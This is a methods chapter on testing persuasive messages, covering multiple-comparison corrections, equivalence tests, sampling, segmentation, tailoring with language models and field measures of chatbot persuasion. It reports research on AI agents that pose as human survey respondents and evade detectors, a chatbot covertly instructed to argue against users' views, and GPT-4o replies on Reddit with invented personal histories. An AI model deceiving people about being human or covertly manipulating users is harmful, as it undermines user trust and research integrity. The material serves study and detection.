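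The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 messages, each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of any false positive to 5% at most, but a test with 80% power to detect a 3-point effect then needs about 940 people per group instead of 490. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

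The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the messages it selects. The team ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than its rank × 0.05 ÷ 20, and selects every message up to that point. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.012, and the others are all above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so this procedure selects three messages, whereas Bonferroni and Holm select only one. Benjamini–Hochberg makes sense for choosing messages to retest, but a stricter procedure is better for announcing that a particular message works.

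A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the team might report. Twenty messages, three outcomes and four segments make 240 comparisons, about 12 of which would be significant at the 5% level by chance if no message had any effect. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids most of this problem.

### No effect found, or large effects ruled out

When a result is not significant, the confidence interval shows whether the effect could still be large enough to matter. For example, if the city has decided that effects smaller than two points don't matter, the interval shows whether an effect of two points or more is still plausible.

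| Estimated effect (95% interval) | Effect found? | Effects of two points or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (2.5 to 5.5) | Yes | No |
| 1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) | No | No |
| 0.2 (−1.3 to 1.7) | No | Yes |
| 0.7 (0.2 to 1.2) | Yes | Yes |

The second row is message A. The city can report that it found no significant effect, but not that the message doesn't work. The message in the last row has an effect, but it is too small to matter to the city.

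Researchers can test formally for the absence of an important effect with an equivalence test. They set the limits in advance, here −2 and 2 points, and check that the whole interval lies between them. The usual version runs a one-sided 5% test against each limit, which is the same as using a 90% interval. If a message truly has no effect, a test with 80% power to show this needs about 1,210 people per group, even with the earlier question:

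2(1.645 + 1.28)² × 28² × 0.36 ÷ 2² ≈ 1,210

Tightening the limits to one point either way raises the number to about 4,830.

Researchers also misuse null results when they check their own assumptions. In experiments where each person responds to two versions of something, the first version may affect the response to the second. Researchers often run a significance test for this carryover and combine both sets of answers if the result is not significant. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, took data that had passed this test and lowered the second answers by 0.20 for people who had seen the versions in one of the two orders. The altered data also passed, although the change reduced the combined estimate from about 0.28 to 0.18 on a three-point scale.

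Clifford and colleagues' six studies found no significant difference between designs that ask people's opinions before they read the message and designs that don't, but the studies had too few participants to rule out the 20% shrinkage in effects that Jordan and colleagues later found. If asking beforehand makes effects 20% smaller, an equivalence test that rules out effects of two points or more among people who were asked rules out only effects of about 2.5 points or more among people who weren't (2 ÷ 0.8).

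## Recruiting a diverse audience and comparing its segments

The city can use a sample-size formula to decide how many people to test, but not which people. Residents who join paid surveys may react to message B differently from those who never would, and drivers may react differently from bus passengers.

### Who takes part

Most online experiments find their participants in one of three ways.

| Source | How people get in | Whom they represent |
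|---|---|---|
| Paid crowd | They sign up to a site that pays for small tasks | People who use that site |
| Quota sample | A company fills fixed numbers for each age, sex and region, usually from volunteers | The population on those traits, but not necessarily on others |
| Probability panel | A company draws addresses at random and invites the people who live there, often lending equipment to those who are offline | The population, apart from those who decline |

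A company can recruit the right number of women over 65, but only from those willing to answer surveys online. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) recruited equal numbers of men and women through the survey site Prolific, and its sample still leaned liberal and Democratic. Probability panels are the most representative of the three because people can join only by invitation, although most people who are invited decline. They cost more and have fewer members, which is a problem for a test that needs thousands of people.

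An unrepresentative sample usually distorts the average opinion more than the effect of a message. Suppose half the city's adults take the bus and half drive. Without a message, bus passengers average 60 on the support scale and drivers average 40. Message B raises support by five points among bus passengers and three among drivers, so its effect across the city is four points. In a paid sample where 80% take the bus and the rest drive, average support without the message is 56 instead of 50, but the message's effect is 4.6 points instead of 4.

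If message B moved everyone by four points, a sample of only bus passengers would give the right answer. An effect found in one sample transfers to another population when the traits that differ between them don't change the effect. If one of those traits does change the effect, the city can correct for it by weighting, in this case by counting each driver more heavily until drivers make up half the total. That brings the estimate back to four points, but 1,000 participants then give only about as much precision as 640 would without weighting. Weighting also can't correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as trust in the city government.

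Weighting also can't represent people who are missing altogether, perhaps because they have no internet access, don't read the survey's language well or distrust researchers. Suppose 15% of adults would never join an online study, and message B moves everyone else by four points. The effect across the city is 3.4 points if the message does nothing to the missing 15%, and 4.6 if it moves them by eight. Giving extra weight to the oldest participants won't show which figure is right, because an 80-year-old who takes online surveys may have little in common with one who has never owned a computer.

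The city would have to reach some of these residents by post, by phone or in person. With 200 of them, it could estimate the message's effect on this group only to within about 4.7 points either way. But because the group is a small part of the population, an error of that size would shift the estimate for the whole city by only about 0.7 points.

### When the participant is an AI

Researchers who recruit online now also have to check whether their participants are people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete a typical survey for about five cents. The agent kept its answers consistent with an invented person's age, education, income and politics. It could also imitate human reading speeds, mouse movements and typing mistakes. It failed ten of 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks,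 such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Some newer checks use tasks that are easy for an AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7% of these.

Agents could bias a persuasion test in either direction. If 10% of each group are agents that ignore the message, a four-point effect will measure as 3.6 points. Agents that guess what the researchers hope to find, and answer accordingly, will inflate the effect. Westwood gave the agent an experiment on whether people are more willing to support a military strike against a non-democracy than against a democracy. The agent's responses showed an effect about 24 points larger than that among human participants in Mummolo and Peterson's version. If 5% of a sample behaved like this agent, the measured effect would rise by about 1.2 points. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare,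 the agent exaggerated the effect by only 3 points.

Researchers disagree about how many AI agents take part in real studies. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its detector flagged 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and 1% or less from each of the other platforms. The flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. But *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. The two studies used different tests, and some of those who failed may have been people getting help from a chatbot.

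Prolific paid for Gordon's study and made the detector it tested, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The detector caught all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and cleared all 124 that humans had. With so few trials, it could still miss as many as about 2.4% of AI-completed surveys or wrongly flag a similar share of human ones, and the trials covered only five kinds of agent. Westwood objects that outside researchers can't check the tool.

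Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood's paper treats three different problems as one: people who use a language model to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when given the link, and agents that stay undetected on their own in a managed panel. Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent in a managed panel would also need a believable account history and have to avoid the panel company's checks on devices and behaviour. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected this reply, and two of its five authors have worked for or advised Prolific. The distinction is still useful because passing one survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a false identity for months.

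On some recruitment sites, many participants answer with a chatbot's help. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and judged that AI had helped with under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm individual cases. This matters most when participants have to write. If a participant in a test of a persuasive chatbot pastes in replies from another chatbot, the conversation is between two AIs.

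Each of the current checks can be evaded. Xu and Malkin found that agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity often admitted to being AI when a survey asked, but in Westwood's tests most models posed as human after a simple instruction to do so. Records of copying and pasting can expose a person who pastes in a chatbot's answers, but not an agent that types one letter at a time. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that software for recognising AI-written text did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. Combining several clues from respondents' behaviour worked better, although an agent's owner can write instructions to defeat any one of them.

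The share of a check's flags that are correct also depends on how common AI use is in the sample. Prolific says that its check for AI-assisted answers wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine answers, and that 98.7% of the answers it flags involve AI. If AI had helped with only 1% of answers and the check caught 90% of those, the second figure would drop to about 60%.

Asking participants not to use AI can be enough to prevent it. Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 Prolific participants and found no sign that any of them had used AI. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, however, lowered the quality of the answers.

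Human participants can be a bigger problem than agents. In Gordon's study, differences in participant quality between platforms mattered several times more than agents or AI help. Panels that recruit and manage their own members did best and cost the least per good response. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* recounts how the psychologist Leib Litman investigated suspected bots and concluded that many were people abroad with poor English who were trying to earn money.

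The city should therefore choose a panel that verifies its members. It should also run its own checks before random assignment, since removing people afterwards could unbalance the groups. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, would require any survey that uses AI to disclose how many of its respondents were human.

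### Three ways to divide an audience

Audience segmentation means dividing an audience into groups using traits measured before anyone sees the message. The city might do this to check whether a message that works on average puts drivers off, or to decide who should get which message.

The simplest segments are demographic, such as age, income, neighbourhood or how people travel to work. The city can look up how many residents belong to each segment and can often reach them separately, for example with posters in car parks. It can build these segments without statistical analysis, but people of the same age and income can have very different views about traffic.

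Other segments group people by what they already think. Global Warming's Six Americas, which researchers at Yale and George Mason universities introduced in 2009, sorts Americans into the alarmed, concerned, cautious, disengaged, doubtful and dismissive. The researchers gave a long questionnaire to a national sample, then used latent class analysis, a method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. The city could do the same with questions about traffic, air quality and taxes. To check the result, it should split its respondents in half, build segments from each half separately, and see whether they match.

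A cheaper version divides people by their first answer on the support scale. Each segment needs its own control group, because people who give an extreme first answer tend to give a milder one next time, even without a message.

People who share an opinion may still respond differently to a message, so segments based on opinion can miss differences in response. A causal forest is an algorithm that looks for those differences directly. It uses many decision trees to search the results of a randomised experiment for traits that go with larger or smaller effects. Each tree takes a random part of the data and splits people by one trait at a time, perhaps separating drivers from everyone else and then older drivers from younger ones. At each step it chooses the split that makes the message's effects in the two branches differ most. It then estimates the effect in each branch from a second set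 of people, whose data it didn't use to choose the splits. Averaging over all the trees gives a predicted effect for each person.

An algorithm that searches this hard for differences will find some in pure noise, so its predictions need to be tested on new people. Suppose the forest predicts that message B will move the more responsive half of the city by seven points and the other half by one. The city runs a second randomised experiment, uses the same forest to sort the new participants into two halves, and measures effects of 4.5 and 3.5 points. The measured difference is one point instead of the predicted six, so the city would gain little by treating the two halves differently.

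Demographic and opinion segments need the same kind of check. If the city noticed a difference between segments only after looking through its results, it should test for that difference again in a new experiment.

### Comparing the effects in two segments

An effect that is significant in one segment but not in another doesn't show that the message worked only on the first, though researchers often report it that way. Suppose 500 bus passengers and 500 drivers take part in a test of message B, with half of each segment in the control group. The estimated effect is 4 points for bus passengers, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.9, and 2 points for drivers, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.9. Only the effect for bus passengers is significant. But the difference between the two effects is 2 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 6.2, so the message may have worked equally well on both segments or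 better on drivers.

If the true effect were 3 points in both segments, a test of this size would find a significant effect in exactly one of them about half the time, so it is easy to conclude wrongly that the segments differ.

To compare the segments properly, the city has to estimate the difference itself, which it can do by adding two terms to its regression:

final answer = a + b × message + c × first answer + d × driver + e × (message × driver) + error

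*Driver* is 1 for drivers and 0 for bus passengers. The message's effect is *b* for bus passengers and *b* + *e* for drivers, so *e* is the difference between the two effects. The interval around *e* shows how precisely the study estimated that difference.

Such comparisons need far more people than an overall effect does. These totals assume 80% power and a question about the charge beforehand.

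| Aim | People in total |
|---|---|
| Detect a 3-point effect in the whole audience | 980 |
| Detect a 3-point difference between the effects in two equal halves | 3,900 |
| Detect a 1.5-point difference between the effects in two equal halves | 15,700 |

The second total is four times the first. Each half contains half the participants, which doubles the variance of its estimated effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Unequal segments require even more people. If drivers were a fifth of the participants, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 6,100 people, so it is better to recruit equal numbers of each segment and weight the overall result afterwards.

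Six segments make 15 possible pairs, so the city also has to account for multiple comparisons. It can do this by shrinking each segment's estimate towards the overall average, as with a set of messages.

### How much audiences differ

Coppock finds that groups mostly move in the same direction and by similar amounts, even when their initial views are far apart. Velez and colleagues cite a study of 59 randomised experiments on political advertisements, which similarly found small effects whoever sent the advertisement and whoever saw it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, interpret Coppock and others as showing that political information persuades people provided it doesn't come with strong cues about which group the sender belongs to. A message that presents the congestion charge as one party's policy might well divide readers in a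 way that four sentences about bus journeys would not.

There is some evidence of larger differences. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was more than twice as large among people who initially disagreed with a policy as among those who agreed. Akbulut and colleagues' results in India often differed from those in the UK and the US. *Sensed but Not Told* cites a study in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments depended on people's earlier position and how much they knew about the topic.

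These findings don't necessarily contradict Coppock. Effects of three and five points are both small and in the same direction, but the difference would matter to a city choosing where to spend its money. Very few single experiments include the thousands of people needed to detect it, so an experiment in which all segments seemed to respond alike may have been too small. Still, a team that has only its own modest test should assume, as Coppock found, that segments respond similarly until a large experiment shows otherwise.

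### Testing whether tailored messages work better

Tailoring means giving people different messages to suit their traits, and it is called microtargeting when the groups are narrow. Tailoring may not help even if some groups are easier to persuade than others. The table gives invented effects, in points, for two cities where half the adults ride the bus and half drive.

| City and message | Bus passengers | Drivers | Average |
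|---|---|---|---|
| Northport, journey times | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Northport, road repairs | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Southport, journey times | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Southport, road repairs | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In Northport, bus passengers are much easier to persuade, but the message about journey times works better for both groups, so tailoring messages to each group gains nothing. In Southport, the two groups are equally persuadable on average, but they respond best to different messages. Sending each group the message that works better for it produces an effect of 5 points instead of 4.

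To test tailoring, researchers randomly assign each person to one of four conditions: a message matched to their traits, a mismatched message written for someone with different traits, the best generic message, or no message. Comparing the matched and mismatched messages shows whether the match matters, because the model tailored both in the same way. Judging whether tailoring is worthwhile requires comparing the matched message with the generic one. In Southport, matched messages beat mismatched ones by 2 points, but tailoring would gain only 1 point over sending everyone the same message.

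Hackenburg and Margetts used this design with GPT-4, which wrote a new 200-word message for each participant. For the matched messages, the model received up to nine facts about the person, such as age, education and party. The effects are in points.

| Issue | Matched | Mismatched | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
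| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On NATO, the generic message did significantly better than both the matched and mismatched messages. The matched message also did significantly better than the mismatched one, so a study without a generic message would have made tailoring look successful. On average across the issues, matched messages did 1.4 points worse than generic ones. The published p-value of 0.226 implies an interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely. Each extra fact about the person added only 0.13 points, which was not significant.

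Age was the only one of six subgroup comparisons to give a significant result. People aged 46 or over changed their views more after tailored messages than younger people did. If the six tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%. If older people would also have changed their views more after a generic message, the result is not evidence for tailoring.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may appeal to nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe. GPT-4 may also have relied on stereotypes that put people off, which would help explain why tailored messages did worse than generic ones on two issues.

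Other researchers have found that tailoring works. In four studies by Matz and colleagues (2024), which *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) summarises, messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles worked better than messages without personalisation. Matz and Jacob Teeny argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected to find no benefit from tailoring, because they used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological ones. They also doubted that GPT-4 had personalised the messages enough. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept this second criticism, as their participants were only about 4 percentage points more likely to think that a matched message would appeal to someone somewhat like them. They defend their use of demographic facts by arguing that these strongly shape political opinions and are what campaigns have on file.

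They also point out that several of the studies on the other side did not measure changes in opinion in a randomised experiment. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, estimated that matching advertisements to personality would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But they counted people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement's persuasiveness was above the midpoint of a five-point scale, and such ratings are a poor guide to which messages change minds. The disagreement could therefore come from the traits used for tailoring, the outcome measured or both. An experiment that randomly assigned people to demographic or psychological tailoring and measured opinions in both groups could separate these explanations.

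Later experiments on opinions have found small gains or none. Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, on immigration and on what teachers may say about politics, with about 1,800 Americans in each. GPT-4's tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than its generic ones, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points. The researchers found in the texts that tailoring had changed the presentation but hardly changed the main arguments. We can therefore infer little from these results about what would happen if a model gave drivers and bus passengers different reasons to support the charge.

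Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest test, using conversations with British adults. They tried three ways of using information about the listener. The first put the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it into the model's prompt. The second trained the model on conversations that included such information along with demographic and political facts. The third used all of this information to choose the most promising reply at each turn. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. A gain of that size would also fit the results of Argyle and colleagues and of Hackenburg and Margetts, whose experiments were too small to detect it. The city would need about 24,000 people in each group to detect such a gain in the congestion-charge test.

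Some results that seem to favour tailoring compare AI with people instead of comparing tailored with untailored AI. Noels and colleagues describe live debates, run by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human opponents when it had no personal information and significantly more persuasive than them when it had some. This doesn't establish that the information helped, which would take a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that AI-written donation appeals did better than human ones at every level of personalisation, which is also a comparison between AI and human writers.

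In all of these tests, the model had to guess what would suit each person. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, instead measured how different groups responded to existing advertisements, then used machine learning to choose which one each new person should see. When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, this beat the other strategies by an average of 70% or more, although the advantage came mainly from one of the two policies tested. The gains were smaller in a second experiment, where campaigns could also choose which policy to talk about. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that matching on a single trait worked as well as matching on several. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used a similar design during the 2020 US election, with five advertisements against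 Joe Biden. People who saw a randomly chosen advertisement provided the data for the matching model and also served as its comparison group.

For the city, this means testing its drafts on drivers and bus passengers and sending each group the draft that did best with it. But each contest then has fewer readers per draft. In the earlier test of 20 messages with 70 readers each, the winner's true advantage over the average message was about 1.7 points. With two separate contests and 35 readers per message in each, the winners' advantage would fall to about 1.3 points if drivers and bus passengers responded to every message in the same way. Tailoring therefore helps only if matching messages to groups adds more than the roughly 0.4 points lost.

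## Measuring persuasion outside paid surveys

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to see the message, give it at least some attention and, if the test involves a chatbot, discuss an assigned subject. People outside these studies may do none of this. A resident who gets an email about the city's chatbot can delete the email, leave the chat after one line or ask about something else, such as parking permits.

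The effect of a message on a whole population is therefore a product:

total change = people reached × share exposed × average effect on each person exposed

Suppose the city posts message B to 200,000 residents as a leaflet, and emails another 200,000 a link to a chatbot that raised support by eight points in a survey. As before, if one in five people reads the leaflet, message B's four-point effect shrinks to an average of 0.8 points. If one in a hundred people talks to the chatbot and moves by eight points, average support in the second group rises by 0.08 points. The leaflet therefore raises average support ten times as much as the chatbot does, even though its effect on each person who reads it is half as large.

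"Exposed" has to mean the same thing both times it appears in the formula. If the eight points came from ten-minute conversations, someone who typed "hello" and left doesn't count as exposed. People who choose to talk about traffic may also react differently from people a survey company paid to do so.

### The 73 people in 8,000

One estimate of the share of people exposed to AI persuasion spread widely in 2026. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

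In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to have a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users shown the advertisement, 102 typed at least one statement to the chatbot and 73 typed at least two. Most of the rest ignored the advertisement, as people usually do, which is different from turning down a political conversation. Someone already using a chatbot for something else might be far more willing to have a political conversation with it.

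Chen and colleagues ran the advertisements to find out what it costs to persuade someone. In a survey experiment, they had compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three policies, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

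To turn these results into costs, the researchers had to guess how much of the video's effect would remain outside a survey. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1% because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, but they assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its survey effect. The second row of the table uses the 14% median instead of 1%. A persuaded voter here means one additional supporter of the policy.

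| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement, 1% of survey effect | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Video advertisement, 14% of survey effect | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

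The chatbot looks cheaper in the published comparison, at $48 to $74 versus $100 for the video. But with the median expert's answer, the chatbot costs roughly seven to ten times as much as the video. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people who came through Meta engaged with it less than Prolific participants did. The $53 figure counts everyone who typed at least one statement. Counting only the 73 people who typed two raises it to about $74.

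Chatbots were also harder to use on a large scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so chatbot conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. If people kept responding at the same rate, showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 voters.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

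Field experiments can replace some of this guesswork by testing messages where people encounter them in ordinary life, or close to it. Velez and colleagues built a working chatbot with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, even though the study paid participants.

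For the first four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group, 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income. When a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot was supposed to add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. If there was no natural opening, it was supposed to leave basic income out. The other two groups, 1,738 people in total, used the chatbot without this instruction. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

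The researchers had assigned 632 users of the ordinary chatbot to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey, and 514 of them took the survey. Everyone else who took it chatted about autumn. The researchers could then compare the effect of the covert persuasion with that of a standard survey experiment on the same population.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
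|---|---|---|
| Three-question scale, standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Average answer, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert arguments. The covert effect was statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned, but a two-sided interval just reaches zero. None of the seven weekly surveys during the treatment showed a detectable effect.

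The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the arguments, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income in conversation with 60% of the covert group. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

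### The effect on each person exposed

Because 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, the effect on the people exposed is larger:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations

This calculation assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people to whom the chatbot never mentioned basic income, which would be false if the instruction also slanted replies about welfare in general. It also assumes that the people exposed had not encountered the same arguments from the ordinary chatbot. The second assumption seems safe, since only about 1% of the people using the ordinary chatbot heard their assigned side of the argument.

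Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition of exposure, which counted people as exposed only if the chatbot argued its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share exposed by 51 percentage points. Their estimate is 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

Low exposure explains only a small part of the gap between the overt and covert effects. If a covert mention had moved the people exposed to it as much as an overt conversation did, the effect across the whole covert group would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22 standard deviations, instead of 0.034. Low exposure reduced the covert effect by a factor of 1.7, and the weaker effect on each person exposed reduced it by a further factor of 6.3.

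Both of the chatbot's models could persuade people. In a test before the launch, single conversations about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. But in the field experiment, sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

The covert effect had probably also faded somewhat by the final survey, whereas the overt effect was measured immediately. Among people who had raised a suitable subject within 24 hours of the survey, the effect per person exposed was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the overt effect. This result is only suggestive, because who raised such a subject in that period was not random.

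The researchers' earlier test on the same platform suggests that it also matters whether people are led to discuss the chosen subject. They paid people to discuss social media, and the chatbot with a hidden instruction to defend social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced version. That is about three times the effect on each person exposed to the arguments about basic income, though the subjects differ and views of social media may be easier to change.

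More exposure didn't clearly increase the covert effect. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but the estimated change in the effect was −0.003 for each standard deviation of predicted chances, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038. The upper end is larger than the average effect, so repeated exposure could still matter a good deal.

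### How far the result extends

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about money. They expect smaller effects on a divisive issue or in a prominent election. On their platform, 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems, compared with 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. Paying participants for ten conversations a week probably also created more chances to bring up basic income.

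Other features of the study could have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to persuade. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month before the arguments began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. They also answered a question about basic income every week, which may have encouraged them to stick to their earlier answers.

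A more forceful chatbot might have persuaded people more, but they would also have been more likely to notice the attempt. Compared with people using the ordinary chatbot, the covert group rated theirs 0.12 standard deviations more biased and 0.13 more intent on persuading them. The overt chat raised those ratings by 1.28 and 1.55 standard deviations. People in the covert group were also slightly less willing to keep using their chatbot or recommend it, although they did not send detectably fewer messages. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would risk losing customers if it tried to persuade them more effectively.

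### Whether surveys overstate real influence

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's success at persuasion in experiments has not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that but lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli reasons that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had worked.

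The election results are weak evidence because nobody knows whether Republicans would have lost by more without the advertisements. A four-point polling error would also hide an effect of half a point. And watching an advertisement made with AI is different from talking with a chatbot, so even if the advertisements failed, that would be little evidence about whether such conversations persuade people.

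Tadepalli's exposure figures are more useful. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of those it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Of every million voters targeted, 17,000 replied and 1,700 to 3,400 stayed engaged for at least an hour. Even if everyone who replied moved by ten points, the average across all targeted voters would rise by only 0.17 points.

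In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* lists the difficulty of reaching target audiences among several reasons people have overestimated AI's influence on elections.

One reply is that successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, and the influence operations that companies catch may be clumsier than the ones they miss. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists extremist recruitment and influence operations among recent uses of AI, but cautions that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

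Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, cites an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly posted replies written by GPT-4o on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Some replies invented personal histories, such as being a rape victim. The researchers' accounts seem to have changed minds more often than 98% of real users did. Linch considers the deception unethical but realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too. The forum is still much like a paid survey, because its users ask for arguments and read them. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of impact elsewhere than to this experiment, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

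Covert persuasion by a widely used chatbot may be easier to detect than covert posts. Velez and colleagues point out that the persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies, so outsiders could regularly send it the same questions and check whether its answers change. This would reveal the attempt but wouldn't measure its effect on users.

Another reply is that small effects can decide close contests. Suppose a candidate is heading for 49.8% of the vote, 40% of voters use the same chatbot, and the chatbot raises the candidate's support among them by one percentage point. The candidate then wins with 50.2%. But this example assumes that votes shift as easily as opinions on basic income, and that nobody notices and campaigns against the company. The one-point effect is also uncertain, since its interval includes zero.

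Habits are also changing, and the share of people exposed could rise much faster than the effect on each person. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. The share of people who have such conversations is larger, because each person has many conversations. The covert group averaged 65 each over eight weeks. If every conversation had an independent 0.5% chance of being about elections, 28% of people would have at least one (1 − 0.995⁶⁵). The real share is probably lower because a few people who follow politics closely are likely to have most of these conversations.

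The evidence supports the claim that survey results overstate how much the same models persuade people in ordinary use. It doesn't support Tadepalli's broader claim that persuasion in studies fails to translate to the real world, because nobody has measured most real-world influence against a control group. A team that reports reach, exposure and the effect on each person separately can at least update the result when one of them changes.

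### Why views and shares don't measure a propaganda campaign

When there is no control group, people often judge propaganda campaigns by their output or audience. The number of posts measures effort, and a language model makes posts very easy to produce. Views can come from bots, people who scroll past, or the same few people repeatedly. Shares may come from people who already agreed or from the campaign's own accounts. Tadepalli describes operations that used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

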